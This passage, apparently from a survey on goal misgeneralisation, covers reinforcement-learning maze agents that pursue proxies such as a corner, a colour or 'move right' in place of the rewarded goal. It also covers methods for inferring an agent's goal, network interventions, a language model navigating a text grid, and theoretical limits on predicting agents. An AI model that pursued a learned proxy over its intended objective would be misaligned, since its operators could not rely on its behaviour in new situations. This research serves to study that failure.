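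This seems to conflict with the earlier experiment in which a mouse trained on a yellow gem chose a yellow star over a red gem. Brown and Young connect their result to the known tendency of convolutional networks, which are commonly used for images, to classify things by shape. The earlier mice also had convolutional networks, so that tendency alone can't explain the difference. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek studied the related experiment with the yellow line and traced the apparent preference for colour to the channel through which each agent detected its goal. Yellow occupies two channels, while Brown and Young's red, blue and green occupy one each. The experiments also used different shapes and networks, and neither study changed these one at a time, so the cause of the difference is still unknown.

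The two-stage agents kept some of what they had learned in the first stage. After training on a blue diamond and then a red cross, an agent still valued blue objects and diamonds far more than an agent trained only on the red cross did. To check whether this was general, Brown and Young compared agents whose training differed only in one feature of the first goal. Agents that had trained on the feature in the first stage valued it much more at the end of training than the others did, although the second stage never rewarded them for it.

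The effect was different when the two goals shared a feature. An agent trained on a red diamond and then a red cross came to value red even more, but it valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross did. Reversing the order of two such goals could therefore change an agent's final preferences considerably, while the order made little difference when the goals had nothing in common.

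### Simulating the training history

Brown and Young explain these effects with a method they call latent policy gradients. Instead of simulating the whole network, which has 4.8 million parameters, they simulate ten hidden numbers, as many as there are colours and shapes. These form a vector w. Another vector, φ, describes an object by putting a 1 for its colour, a 1 for its shape and a 0 everywhere else. The object's value is

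v = φ · Sw,

where S is a matrix that sets how strongly each feature registers and how far training on one feature spills over to others. If the object is alone in a maze, the modelled agent reaches it with probability eᵛ/(1 + eᵛ). If there are two objects, it reaches each with a probability proportional to eᵛ, and "neither" counts as a third option with a value of 0.

The simulated training adjusts w to make reaching the goal more likely, with a bonus of τ times the entropy of the outcome. The bonus stops the probability from going all the way to 1. The gradient contains the factor 1 − τv, so the adjustment stops when the goal's value reaches 1/τ. Each adjustment is in the same direction, Sᵀφ, and this gives the result of a whole training stage in one step:

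w_new = w + [(1/τ − φ · Sw) / ‖Sᵀφ‖²] Sᵀφ.

The numerator is the gap between the goal's current value and its target. The formula gives the smallest change to w that closes this gap.

This example uses round numbers, not fitted ones. Let S be the identity matrix, so that each feature has its own number and a change to one does not affect the others. All the numbers start at 0, and 1/τ is 4. The first goal is a red cross and the second is a blue cross.

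| | Red | Blue | Cross | Value of red cross | Value of blue cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After the red cross | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| After the blue cross | 2 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 4 |

In the first stage, the gap is 4 and the two features of the goal share it equally. In the second stage, the blue cross already has a value of 2 because it is a cross, so the gap is only 2, and blue and cross gain 1 each. The agent now reaches a blue cross on its own about 98% of the time, but the red cross has a value of 5, higher than when it was the goal. The modelled agent therefore chooses the red cross, its earlier goal, about 73% of the time when offered both, since e⁵/(e⁵ + e⁴) is about 0.73.

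This small case contains all the effects in the experiment. Red keeps its value because nothing in the second stage acts on it. The shared feature, cross, grows stronger. Blue ends at 1, whereas training on the blue cross alone would have given it 2. Swapping the two stages would reverse the preference. If the second goal were a blue ring, all four features would end at 2 in either order.

Brown and Young point out the resemblance to the Rescorla–Wagner model of conditioning in animals, which predicts an effect called blocking. An animal that has learned to expect food after a light learns little about a tone that later accompanies the light, because the light already predicts the food. Similarly, the agent here learns little about blue because the cross already predicts most of the reward.

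Brown and Young estimated a τ of 0.698, so 1/τ is about 1.43 instead of 4, and a starting value of −0.372 for every hidden number. With their fitted S, training on a red cross raises the value of crosses about twice as much as the value of red. Training on a red diamond raises red somewhat more than diamonds, in line with the preferences of the two agents described above. For the red cross and blue cross, the formula with all the fitted numbers gives a preference of about 62% for the earlier goal.

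### How well the history predicts

Brown and Young compared the method with simpler or different versions to see which parts mattered. They measured the error as the average KL divergence, a standard measure of how far predicted probabilities are from observed frequencies, over three outcomes (reaching one object, the other or neither). A perfect prediction has a KL divergence of 0.

| Model | Error on training histories left out of the fit | Fitted to one stage, tested on two | Fitted without distractors, tested with them |
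|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.153 | 0.185 | 0.154 |
| Ignores the order of the stages | 0.155 | 0.202 | 0.158 |
| Adds pairs of features, limits spillover | 0.164 | 0.201 | 0.165 |
| No spillover between features | 0.179 | 0.207 | 0.176 |
| Uses only the last stage | 0.207 | 0.264 | 0.190 |
| Equal probabilities | 0.368 | 0.378 | 0.366 |

The version that uses only the last training stage does much worse than the full method, so the first stage matters. The middle column is the hardest test, because there the full method predicts agents with two training stages using numbers fitted only to agents with one. Its error was about half the error from assigning equal probabilities.

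Ignoring the order of the stages hardly worsens the predictions. On the left-out histories, the difference from the full method is smaller than the standard error of either figure. Brown and Young conclude that order effects are real but account for little of the variation, and that their model may not capture them fully. Their choice of training histories probably contributes to the small effect of order. Order should matter only if the two goals share exactly one feature, which is true of only 40 of the 96 two-stage agents trained without distractors.

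The 89.73% accuracy of the separate rankings measures how consistent the agents were, not how well their preferences can be predicted from their training. Predicting from the training history, the full method identified the preferred object in 87.71% of clear cases when "neither" counted as an outcome, and in 79.03% when Brown and Young considered only the relative frequencies of the two objects. It used 57 fitted numbers shared by all 298 agents, whereas separate rankings need 7,152.

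A better version of the same model could not reduce this error by much. Brown and Young fitted a value for colour and a value for shape directly to each agent's choices, which gives the lowest error possible for any model that adds the two values. That error was 0.125, compared with 0.151 for the full method on the same data. A model that did not assume the values add up could reach an error as low as 0.092, so some agents' choices apparently depended on particular combinations of colour and shape.

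All the agents had the same architecture and training algorithm, and worked in one kind of maze with at most two training stages. Brown and Young mention that much longer training might weaken the influence of salient features and early goals. They trained each agent with only one random seed, though they argue that the many similar training histories partly make up for this.

The missing seeds could matter a lot. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line on a black background, changing only the seed. Only one, Agent-439, was highly capable and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. A theory that takes only the training procedure as input has to make the same prediction for all 512 agents, so at best it can predict how often such an agent will appear.

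The method also requires a list of the relevant features in advance. Brown and Young's list contains colours and shapes but no places, so the fitted model can't represent the hypothesis that a mouse wants the top-left corner. Adding places would mean training and testing many more agents to measure how strongly places influence what an agent learns to pursue.

Where such a model does apply, it can supply the starting odds for a test. If its prediction is right 79% of the time, the odds start at about 3.8 to 1 in favour of the predicted goal. In the earlier example, testing on one level with the cheese moved to a well-chosen cell multiplied the odds by 9, so one clear result against the prediction would turn the odds against the predicted goal.

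## Whether the agent has a single objective to discover

The tests and inference methods described so far assume that a fairly simple reward function describes the agent. The evidence is mixed. Brown and Young's agents chose between objects consistently enough that a single ranking for each agent predicted most of its choices. But some agents in the corner mazes found the cheese in certain positions and missed it in others, with no obvious pattern. There are also two quite different views of what it would mean for such an agent to have an objective.

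### Two views of what a goal is

In what the philosopher Daniel Dennett calls the physical stance, an observer predicts a thing's behaviour from its construction and the laws of physics. In the intentional stance, the observer predicts it by assuming that the thing has beliefs and desires and acts sensibly on them. Dennett holds that attributing a goal to a system is justified to the extent that it helps to predict the system's behaviour, even if nobody has found the goal inside the system.

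Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) discuss three examples in *Agents and Devices*. A falling stone could be said to want to reach the ground, but Newton's laws explain why its path is a parabola and this description doesn't. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "start heating if it is too cold" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple. A program that plays Go is at the other extreme, because its mechanical description is a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win" is very short. This holds even for a network that picks each move without searching ahead.

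The intentional stance works well for the corner-seeking mouse. Someone who knows only that the mouse wants to reach the top-right corner can predict its route through a new maze. To predict the route from the mouse's habits, they would need to know what it does at every junction.

Alexander Turner and others doubt that training should be expected to produce an objective at all. Their slogan is that reward is not the optimization target. In the maze experiments, the network receives a picture of the maze and returns a probability for each move. The reward is not in the picture, but the training program uses it to adjust the network so that moves that led to reward become more likely in similar situations. This process doesn't require the network to represent or seek the reward. Training could instead produce many separate tendencies, which Turner calls shards, each active in circumstances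 like those in which it was rewarded. Peli, a member of his research team, describes the resulting decisions as coalitions of simple submodules "whose voting-power varies based on context".

These views are compatible up to a point, since Dennett's concerns prediction and Turner's concerns what training builds. If a bundle of tendencies always takes the mouse to the corner, Dennett would say the mouse wants the corner, and Turner could agree that this predicts its behaviour. The two views lead to different expectations when the mouse's choices depend on circumstances that should not matter to an agent with a fixed goal.

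### Comparing agents with devices

Orseau and colleagues treat the two stances as competing hypotheses, that the system is a "device" or an "agent". A device is a rule that converts inputs directly into actions. An agent has a goal and usually takes the best action for it. The observer starts with even odds between the two, works out how probable the observed moves are under each, and uses Bayes' rule to update the odds.

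In the gridworld, a device responds only to its last move and to the kind of cell in front of it. With four possible moves and six kinds of cell, there are 24 situations and 4²⁴ (about 3 × 10¹⁴) possible devices. The calculation averages over all of them, including ones that sometimes deviate from their rule, and over all possible goals and error rates for the agent.

In the walled 5 by 5 level from earlier, for example, the only shortest route to the top-left corner goes one left, two up, one right, two up and four left. All ten moves are correct for an agent that wants that corner. If every error rate is equally likely beforehand, the average probability of ten correct moves is 1/11. If each of the level's 20 open cells is equally likely to be the goal, the agent description gives the route a probability of at least 1/20 × 1/11 = 1/220.

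The device description explains this route poorly. The mouse twice meets a wall while moving up, and it turns right the first time and left the second. When it is moving left with an empty cell ahead, it turns up once and carries on twice. No fixed response to either situation produces this behavior. If the first move counts as its own situation, the formula gives the route a probability of 1/768,000 under the device description, so the odds are about 3,500 to 1 in favor of an agent. For the route of four up and four left in the open training level, the odds are only about 4 to 1, because "go straight on until you meet a wall, then turn left" explains that route nearly as well as the agent description does.

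Langosco and colleagues base their formal definition of goal misgeneralisation on this comparison. A policy misgeneralises its goal if it earns low reward in the new levels and its behaviour there is, on average, more probable under the agent description than under the device description. They checked the definition on four kinds of route in a gridworld, with every accessible cell as a possible goal. In the results below, a lower number means the description fits better.

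| Kind of route | −log probability as agent | −log probability as device | Probability that it is an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training level | 5.7 | 20.8 | 99.99% |
| Goes to the old goal cell after the goal moves | 14.1 | 30 | 99.99% |
| Gets stuck when the start moves | 72 | 69 | 7% |
| Reaches the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 99.99% |

The definition sorted all four correctly. The routes to the old goal cell were e^(30 − 14.1), or about eight million, times more probable under the agent description. But Langosco and colleagues had generated these clear cases for the test, and they acknowledge that the calculation soon becomes intractable in larger environments and that choosing a sensible prior over objectives is hard.

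The result also depends on how capable the devices are. If the list of devices contained every possible computer program, some of them would plan routes to a goal. Orseau and colleagues note that an agent's description as a device would then never be much longer than its description as an agent, because the extra length is at most that of a planning program.

A mouse that goes to the cheese when the cheese is near and otherwise to the corner fits neither category well. It could easily be classed as an agent rather than a device, although no single cell is its goal. Orseau and colleagues give the agent a probability of 1/(t + 1) of switching goals at step t, so one that rarely switches still counts as an agent. The observer can then recognise that the mouse has switched, but can't use this probability to predict the next switch, because it depends on the time step and not on how close the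 cheese is.

### Scoring a goal by how well it predicts

A researcher can ask how well a particular goal predicts a system's actions, instead of asking whether the system is an agent. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a score for this called maximum entropy goal-directedness. The researcher first chooses a utility function, which serves here as the reward function. For each level of competence, from random to perfect, there is a policy that achieves that level and is otherwise as random as possible. In an ordinary gridworld, these policies follow a version of the Boltzmann formula with different values of β. The score is the accuracy of the policy that best predicts the system's actions, minus the accuracy of guessing at random.

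In their example, a mouse stands in the middle of a corridor with cheese at one end, and moves towards the cheese with probability 0.8. Getting the cheese is worth 1 and missing it is worth −1. The best predictor is the policy that also moves towards the cheese with probability 0.8, which corresponds to β = log 2. Its average log-probability for the mouse's moves is

0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 = −0.50.

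Random guessing gives log 0.5 = −0.69, so the score is −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two moves, and one that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69, because its behaviour is just as predictable from the cheese. Doubling all the utilities does not change the score.

Suppose the mouse must choose between cheese and a corner, and it always takes the cheese when the cheese is near and the corner when the cheese is far. If the cheese is near in half the levels, the mouse takes it half the time. The hypothesis "the mouse wants the cheese" then predicts no better than a coin flip and scores 0, while "the mouse wants the cheese when it is near and the corner otherwise" scores 0.69.

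However, the same method can produce a utility function for any mouse that never acts at random. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that every such policy gets the highest possible score if the utility function may depend freely on the policy's own actions. They avoid this by deciding beforehand which variables the utility may depend on, such as the cells the mouse visits. The score therefore measures the evidence those variables provide, and a low score may mean only that the researcher chose the wrong variables.

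They tried the measure in a windy grid of 4 by 10 cells with a cliff along the top. For several reward functions, they measured how well each one predicted its optimal policy. As the goal region grew from one cell to four, the score fell, because more policies do well when the goal is larger. They also used a neural network to search for the utility function with the highest score, and this score stayed high. The optimal policy always went to the nearest goal cells, so a utility function that valued only those cells predicted it better than the reward it was optimal for. This makes no difference in the same grid, but the narrower goal would give the wrong prediction if a new wall blocked the nearest cells.

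The score also covers only the situations the policy encounters. Two policies that differ in a single early move can have very different scores, because that move takes them to different parts of the grid. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that a true goal should keep predicting behaviour after the environment changes, whereas a spurious goal may predict well only where it coincides with the true one. They leave a measure based on this idea to future work.

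### An actor and a critic with different proxies

The agents that Langosco and colleagues trained have an actor, which chooses moves, and a critic, which estimates future reward. The training program uses the critic's estimates to determine which of the actor's moves to reinforce. If training gave an agent a single objective, the actor's moves and the critic's estimates should both reflect it.

In the CoinRun test with the permeable end wall, the critic's value estimate peaked at the wall, but the actor ran on through it. In a separate comparison of 950 images, the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to the critic's estimate. Langosco and colleagues conclude that the critic had learned to value the wall, a proxy for the coin, and that the actor had learned to move right, a proxy for reaching the wall.

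An actor could therefore learn the wrong goal even from a critic that had learned the right one. But the result is weaker evidence against a single objective than it may seem, because only the actor affects what the agent does after training, and "move right" describes that behavior well.

### A mouse whose choice depended on the maze

One of the maze networks provides better evidence because its behaviour is inconsistent. Langosco and colleagues trained it on mazes with the cheese somewhere in the top-right 5 by 5 region. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to it and sometimes went to the top-right corner instead. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) tried to predict which it would do.

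Only mazes that force a choice are useful for this. The paths to the cheese and the corner start out the same and usually separate at what the researchers call a decision square. They ran the mouse in 10,000 random mazes and kept 5,239 that had a decision square and had the cheese outside the training region. The mouse got the cheese in 71.4% of these, so always predicting "cheese" would be right that often. A statistical model was right 82.4% of the time on mazes left out of the fit, using three distances: the steps from the decision square to the cheese, the straight-line distance between those two points, and the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right corner. The shorter each of these was, the more likely the mouse was to take the cheese.

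This pattern is roughly what Turner's view would predict. In training, the mouse was rewarded for moving towards cheese that was close to both it and the corner, and it was most likely to go for the cheese in mazes where the cheese was in a similar position.

The effect of straight-line distance is also hard to explain with two fixed values, one for the cheese and one for the corner. An agent that discounts later rewards should care how many steps away each target is, not how far away it is in a straight line. Peli considers this good evidence against such a simple reward. A cleverer reward might still explain the behavior. For example, the mouse might value being near the corner at every step, value the cheese as a bonus, and not know that reaching the cheese ends the episode. Peli doubts that this would predict the details, but thinks it should be tested fairly.

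The evidence for the three distances varies in strength. Path length and straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese are strongly correlated, so their effects are hard to separate. The evidence is better for path length. When the team edited mazes by hand to lengthen the path while keeping all the straight-line distances the same, the mouse reliably became less likely to head for the cheese. The separate effect of straight-line distance was much less certain, and in a second batch of 10,000 runs, dropping it from the model did not reduce its accuracy. Mini and colleagues still treat the effect as a sign that seeing the cheese nearby activates the pursuit of it.

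Before publishing any of this, Turner, writing as TurnTrout, described the network and its training in *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results* and asked readers to predict how it would behave. One reader, who had already heard a little about the results, expected the mouse generally to head for the corner but to turn towards cheese within about five squares, and expected straight-line distance, not path length, to matter. Another also expected a threshold distance, and gave a 0.5% probability that the network had a single objective that it plans for.

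Both readers correctly predicted that the mouse's choice would depend on how close the cheese was. They also expected a threshold, but Peli found that the probability of taking the cheese changed fairly smoothly with distance. The first reader was also wrong about path length. So people who knew how the network had been trained could predict that its behaviour would be mixed, but not the rule behind it.

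A commenter on Peli's analysis thought that the mixture arose only because training was narrow, and that the mouse would have learned to find the cheese if it had appeared in more varied places. Turner replied that a network trained with cheese anywhere in a 15 by 15 region still went to the corner occasionally. They also disagreed about DreamerV3, a method in which the agent learns a model of its environment. The commenter offered even odds that it would find the cheese in over 90% of test mazes after the same training, and Turner said that he would be somewhat surprised if it did. The later maps of return by cheese position partly support both views, since more varied training reduced the blind spots but often did not remove them.

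### Changing the network instead of the maze

Moving the cheese changes several things at once, including the path length, the straight-line distances and the image the network receives. An intervention on the network changes one internal quantity and leaves the maze as it is. If the mouse's behaviour then changes as predicted, that quantity is a cause of the behaviour, not just a correlate of it.

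The maze network has 128 channels about halfway through, each a 16 by 16 grid of numbers called activations. Mini and colleagues noticed that in 11 of these channels, the location of the high values matched the position of the cheese. To test whether the network used these 11 channels, they replaced the channels' activations with ones recorded in another maze. This changed the most likely move at the decision square in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affect the mouse mainly, but not only, through the position of the cheese.

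The researchers could also redirect the mouse by raising a single activation out of 32,768, in channel 55. The mouse then often went to the part of the maze that corresponded to that activation and ignored the real cheese. This didn't always work, and it was harder to send the mouse to places far from the route to the corner. Changing all 11 channels worked slightly better, and moving the cheese itself worked better still. The network must therefore have had other ways of tracking the cheese that the researchers hadn't found.

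It is less clear that these channels contain a goal. Channel 55 may record only where the cheese is, in which case changing it is like showing the mouse cheese in a false position. A second experiment is ambiguous in the same way. Mini and colleagues recorded the network's activations in a maze with and without the cheese, then subtracted the difference while the mouse was running. This made the mouse much less likely to go for the cheese, but they report that the effect was often equivalent to the network not perceiving cheese at that spot. Jacob Hilton asked whether the CoinRun agent failed to detect the coin or gave it little weight, and the same question applies here.

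Adding the same difference instead of subtracting it had no effect. Adding a similar vector for the top-right corner drew the mouse to the corner, but subtracting it did not keep the mouse away. If the mouse simply weighed one drive against the other, both adding and subtracting each vector should have affected its behavior. "Two competing drives" is therefore only a rough description of this network as well.

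Another experiment on the same network shows why an explanation of a network's internals needs testing on novel states. In mazes like those in training, when channel 121 in the last convolutional layer had a high total activation, the path to the cheese almost always led up, and the mouse went up and found it. Someone who had studied only such mazes would have labelled the channel "the cheese is up". In mazes with the cheese elsewhere, that label was often wrong. When the total was high at a decision square, the mouse still went up in 95% of cases, but it usually moved away from the cheese.

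The experimenter then placed the cheese in the bottom-right corner of 1,000 mazes and compared the original network with a version whose channel 121 activations had been changed. The share of mazes in which the mouse found the cheese rose from 40% to 52%. The difference is far too large to be chance, so the channel was one cause of the failures. The altered mouse still missed the cheese in nearly half the mazes, so there must have been other causes, and a channel that pushed the mouse to the right behaved in much the same way. The experiment doesn't establish that channel 121 represents the corner as a goal, because weakening any upward push should help when the cheese is at the bottom, even if the push is only a habit.

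### A language model in a text gridworld

Unlike the agents discussed so far, which learned what to pursue from reward, a language model can be told its goal. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined whether being told a goal is enough to make such a model behave as if it had one. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, a complete text map of a grid and instructed it to reach the goal square one move at a time. The grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 cells and from completely open to maze-like.

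All of the model's moves were optimal in open grids, but only 66.6% were in the most maze-like ones. Reflecting or rotating the grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. The failures therefore depended on difficulty, not on a preference for some direction or corner like the one the trained mice had.

The model did show some attraction to keys, even useless ones. When a key was needed to open a door, it fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When the researchers removed the door, it still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. In grids with two equally short routes, one of them with a useless key on it, the model picked up the key 67.3% of the time. Arghal and colleagues suspect that it had learned from games to associate keys with progress. The hypothesis that the model's objective is to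 reach the goal square predicts most of its moves, and adding a slight attraction to keys helps to predict the rest.

Researchers trained probes to find out whether the model's mistakes came from a wrong goal or an inaccurate internal map of the grid. A probe is a small separate network trained to recover a fact from a model's activations. The best probes correctly identified the contents of about 70% of cells and located the model and the goal to within two cells on average. The researchers then calculated the best moves on the recovered map. Of the moves that were wrong in the real grid, 57.9% were right on the recovered map, which suggests that many of the mistakes came from an inaccurate map.

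This figure needs some caution because two of the four moves are often optimal in an open space, so a move that is wrong on the real grid can easily be right on another map by chance. The recovered map also predicted the model's moves slightly worse overall than the real grid did (82.5% against about 87%). Recovered maps did better than the real grid only when Arghal and colleagues allowed several candidate positions for the model and the goal, and each extra candidate gives any move another chance to count as correct.

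The probes show that the model contains information about the grid, but not that it uses this information. When the researchers replaced activations with ones from grids where the goal or the model was in a different position, the model's choice of moves changed only if they replaced them in all layers at once. They found nothing like channel 55, where changing one number was enough to change the choice of moves.

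### The cost of a more flexible description

A description with several goals can fit more kinds of behaviour than one with a single goal, so a good fit is weaker evidence for it. Suppose a researcher tests a mouse in ten levels, with the cheese at a different distance in each, and records whether it goes to the cheese or the corner. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible records. The rule "always go to the cheese" fits one of them. The rule "go to the cheese if it is close enough, otherwise go to the corner" fits 11, because the cut-off can fall in 11 places among the ten distances. A rule that specifies a separate goal for each level can fit all 1,024.

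If a mouse's record fits the first rule perfectly, the odds of that rule over random choice rise by a factor of 1,024. A perfect fit to the second rule raises its odds by 1,024/11, or about 93, if all 11 cut-offs were equally likely beforehand. The factor is smaller because the second rule doesn't fix the cut-off in advance. A perfect fit to the third rule doesn't raise its odds at all.

The evidence can far outweigh this penalty. Suppose the mouse takes the cheese in the six nearest levels and goes to the corner in the four farthest, and that a mouse following either rule does what the rule says 90% of the time. Each of the four far levels favours the cut-off rule over "always the cheese" by 9 to 1, so together they favour it by 9⁴ = 6,561 to 1, or about 600 to 1 after dividing by 11.

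For the maze network, the three distances reduced the share of wrong predictions from 28.6% to 17.6%. The researchers measured this on mazes they had not used to fit the model, so the improvement isn't due to overfitting. Mini and colleagues also examined more than a dozen other networks, and the same features mattered in most of them. Adding further distances reduced the share of wrong predictions to about 16%, but some of the weights then changed sign, so that a longer path from the cheese to the corner seemed to make the mouse more likely to go to the cheese. Peli found no sensible interpretation of these weights and advises against trying to interpret them.

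One can always turn the three distances into a single reward function by making the cheese worth more in some mazes than in others. Peli expects such a function to look gerrymandered, and prefers the description in terms of context because it is more compact. The two would predict the same choices at every decision square, but could differ within a single maze if the mouse's priorities change as it moves. A mouse with one fixed reward for the whole maze should not set off for the corner and then turn back for cheese that it could have reached in fewer steps from the start. Statistics from decision squares can't show whether the mouse does this, but the researchers can place it in every open cell of a maze and record which way it would go.

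## What behaviour on new states cannot settle

An agent's actions depend on its beliefs as well as its goal, so a test on novel states examines both at once. A mouse in a maze can miss the cheese because it wants something else or because it is looking for cheese in the wrong place. Even a complete record of where the mouse goes from every cell would leave out what it expects to find there.

### A mouse that sees only the nearest cells

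Suppose the mouse in the 5 by 5 grid sees only its own cell and the cells touching it, including diagonally. It starts in the bottom-right cell, and the cheese is now in the top-right corner. The mouse goes left along the bottom and up the left-hand edge to the top-left corner, and the cheese never comes into view. The mouse may want the corner, or it may want cheese and expect to find it there because the cheese was there in every training episode. The walk is equally probable under both explanations, so it doesn't change the odds between them. The same level did separate the two goals when the mouse could see the whole grid.

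To separate these hypotheses, the researcher has to let the mouse see that the corner is empty. Testing the mouse only once it reaches the corner is a weak test, because episodes always ended there in training. A mouse that stops in the empty corner may be pursuing the corner, or may never have learned what to do next. A better test starts the mouse in the second cell of the top row, beside the corner. Many training routes passed through this cell, so the only new thing in view is the missing cheese. In another level, the researcher can put the cheese on the mouse's other side, so that it sees both the cheese and the empty corner.

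| Level | Mouse that wants the corner | Mouse that wants cheese and expects it in the corner |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese far away and out of sight | Walks to the corner | Walks to the corner |
| Starts beside the empty corner, no cheese in view | Enters the corner | Searches elsewhere |
| Starts between the empty corner and the cheese | Enters the corner | Takes the cheese |

If the mouse enters the empty corner in both of the last two levels, someone could still insist that it wants cheese and believes some is buried there. Any path can be made to fit any goal if the researcher can freely choose the mouse's beliefs afterwards. The researcher can limit this by allowing only beliefs that training could plausibly have produced. Training gave the mouse good reason to expect cheese in the corner, but no reason to expect cheese it couldn't see.

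The same principle works for inferring what people want. In *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026), a robot calculates how much the actions predicted under different goals differ in each state. States where they differ greatly are "critical decision points", because a person's next action there reveals the most about their goal. In the mouse example, the cell beside the empty corner is a critical decision point.

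An observer can also infer beliefs and preferences together. *Inferring the Future by Imagining the Past* (2023) includes a 5 by 10 gridworld in which a student looks for a food truck but cannot see past an opaque wall. In one scene, there is a Korean truck and a Lebanese truck. The model infers that the student now knows about the Lebanese truck and likes Mexican food best. There is no Mexican truck in the grid, so an observer who considered only the trucks present could not have reached this conclusion. In another scene, the model infers that the student probably doesn't know what is behind the wall and likes Korean food least.

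*Understanding Epistemic Language with a Language-augmented Bayesian Theory of Mind* (2024) does this kind of inference exactly by applying Bayes' rule to every combination of goal, initial belief and initial state. To keep the number of beliefs finite, it divides the probability into k equal portions and considers every way of sharing them among the n possible states. This gives (n + k − 1)! / (k!(n − 1)!) beliefs. At the start, the short-sighted mouse can see four cells including its own, so the cheese could be in any of the other 21. There are 1,771 possible beliefs with three portions and about 30 million with ten.

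Researchers can look inside a language model for evidence of beliefs. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) uses a text gridworld like that of Arghal and colleagues, with a key and a locked door. It estimates the model's beliefs with probes on its activations and infers its values from its choices. This separates three reasons for failure: the model may misjudge its state, prefer the wrong outcome, or act inconsistently with the information it has.

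### Two internal models that agree in training

Even when an observer knows an agent's goal, uncertainty about the agent's beliefs can make its behaviour in a new situation unpredictable. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, calculate how much the observer can still predict. They describe both the environment and the agent's beliefs about it with structural causal models. Such a model consists of variables, each with a rule that calculates its value from other variables and hidden random factors. To represent an intervention, the researcher replaces one variable's rule with a fixed value and leaves the other rules unchanged.

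Bellot and colleagues make two main assumptions about the agent. The first is competence, which they call grounding. It means that for every decision d, the agent's internal model gives the same probabilities for all the variables V as the training environment does, or P̂_d(V) = P_d(V), where the hat marks the agent's model. The second is optimality, meaning that the agent chooses the decision with the highest expected utility Y according to its own model. Y lies between 0 and 1 and corresponds to the return in a gridworld.

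In their example, an AI system chooses between two treatments, here called A and B. The outcome, Y, is 1 if the patient does well and 0 otherwise. It depends on both the treatment and the patient's blood pressure, Z, which has two levels, 0 and 1. There are five equally common types of patient, but the observer sees only blood pressure and outcomes. After training, the system has to treat patients who also take a second drug that fixes Z at 1.

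In the table below, each pair of numbers gives the outcome under treatment A and then under treatment B.

| Patient type | Z in training | Outcomes in training, both models | With the drug, first model | With the drug, second model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
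| Average | | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.8, 0.4 |

The two internal models match the training data perfectly, and both favour B on average in training. With the drug, a system with the first model prefers B, and a system with the second prefers A. Both systems have the goal of good outcomes for patients, and they differ only in what their models predict for a situation that training did not include.

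Bellot and colleagues define an agent's preference gap as the difference in expected utility between two decisions, according to the agent's own model. The drug changes nothing for types 1 and 4, who already had Z = 1. In those 40% of patients, B always works and A works half the time, which adds 0.4 to B's average and 0.2 to A's. The data don't show what the drug would do to the other 60%. In the worst case for B, the agent believes that B would fail for all of them and A would work for all of them. The gap in favour of B is then 0.4 − (0.2 + 0.6) = −0.4. In the worst case for A, the gap in favour of A is 0.2 − (0.4 + 0.6) = −0.8. Both gaps are negative, so the observer can't rule out either treatment.

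Theorem 1 turns this calculation into a general test. An agent is *weakly predictable* after a shift if there is at least one decision that cannot be the best under any internal model that fits the data. It is *strongly predictable* if the same single decision is best under every such model. For a shift that sets Z to the value z, where the agent observes nothing else before deciding, an observer can rule out decision d* if and only if some other decision d satisfies

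P_d(z) E_d[Y | z] − (P_d*(z) E_d*[Y | z] + 1 − P_d*(z)) > 0.

Here P_d(z) is how often Z had the value z in training when the agent chose d, and E_d[Y | z] is the average utility in those cases. The first term is the lowest expected utility d could have after the shift, and the bracket is the highest d* could have. If the agent also observes a context c, the formula includes only the known cases with that context and divides each term by P(c, z) + 1 − P(z), calculated for that term's decision. This divisor is the largest share of cases that could have that context after the shift.

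If z is equally common under both decisions, the known advantage of d must exceed the share of cases in which z did not occur. An observer without a context therefore can't rule anything out unless z occurred in more than half of the training cases. When the inequality fails for every other decision, Bellot and colleagues can always construct two internal models that fit the data, one in which d* is better and one in which it is worse. No other analysis of the same data could improve on the test without further assumptions.

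Researchers can justify one such assumption in gridworlds. In the medical example, the hidden patient type affects both blood pressure and the outcome, so patients whose Z is naturally high may differ from patients whose Z was changed by a drug. A researcher who places the cheese at random removes any such hidden link. If the agent's internal model has no such link either, the levels in which the cheese was in a certain cell also show what the agent expects when someone puts it there. Bellot and colleagues show that a milder assumption of this sort tightens their bounds. Such an assumption does not help with cells that never contained cheese in training.

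Observing an agent that is competent in several environments also tightens the bounds, while weaker assumptions about its competence widen them. If the agent's beliefs about training can be slightly wrong, by up to 0.1 on a standard measure of distance between probabilities, the worst cases fall from −0.4 and −0.8 to −0.55 and −0.88. If the agent knows only that something about blood pressure has changed, both worst cases fall to −1 regardless of the data, and the observer can never rule out any decision.

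### When the goal is unknown too

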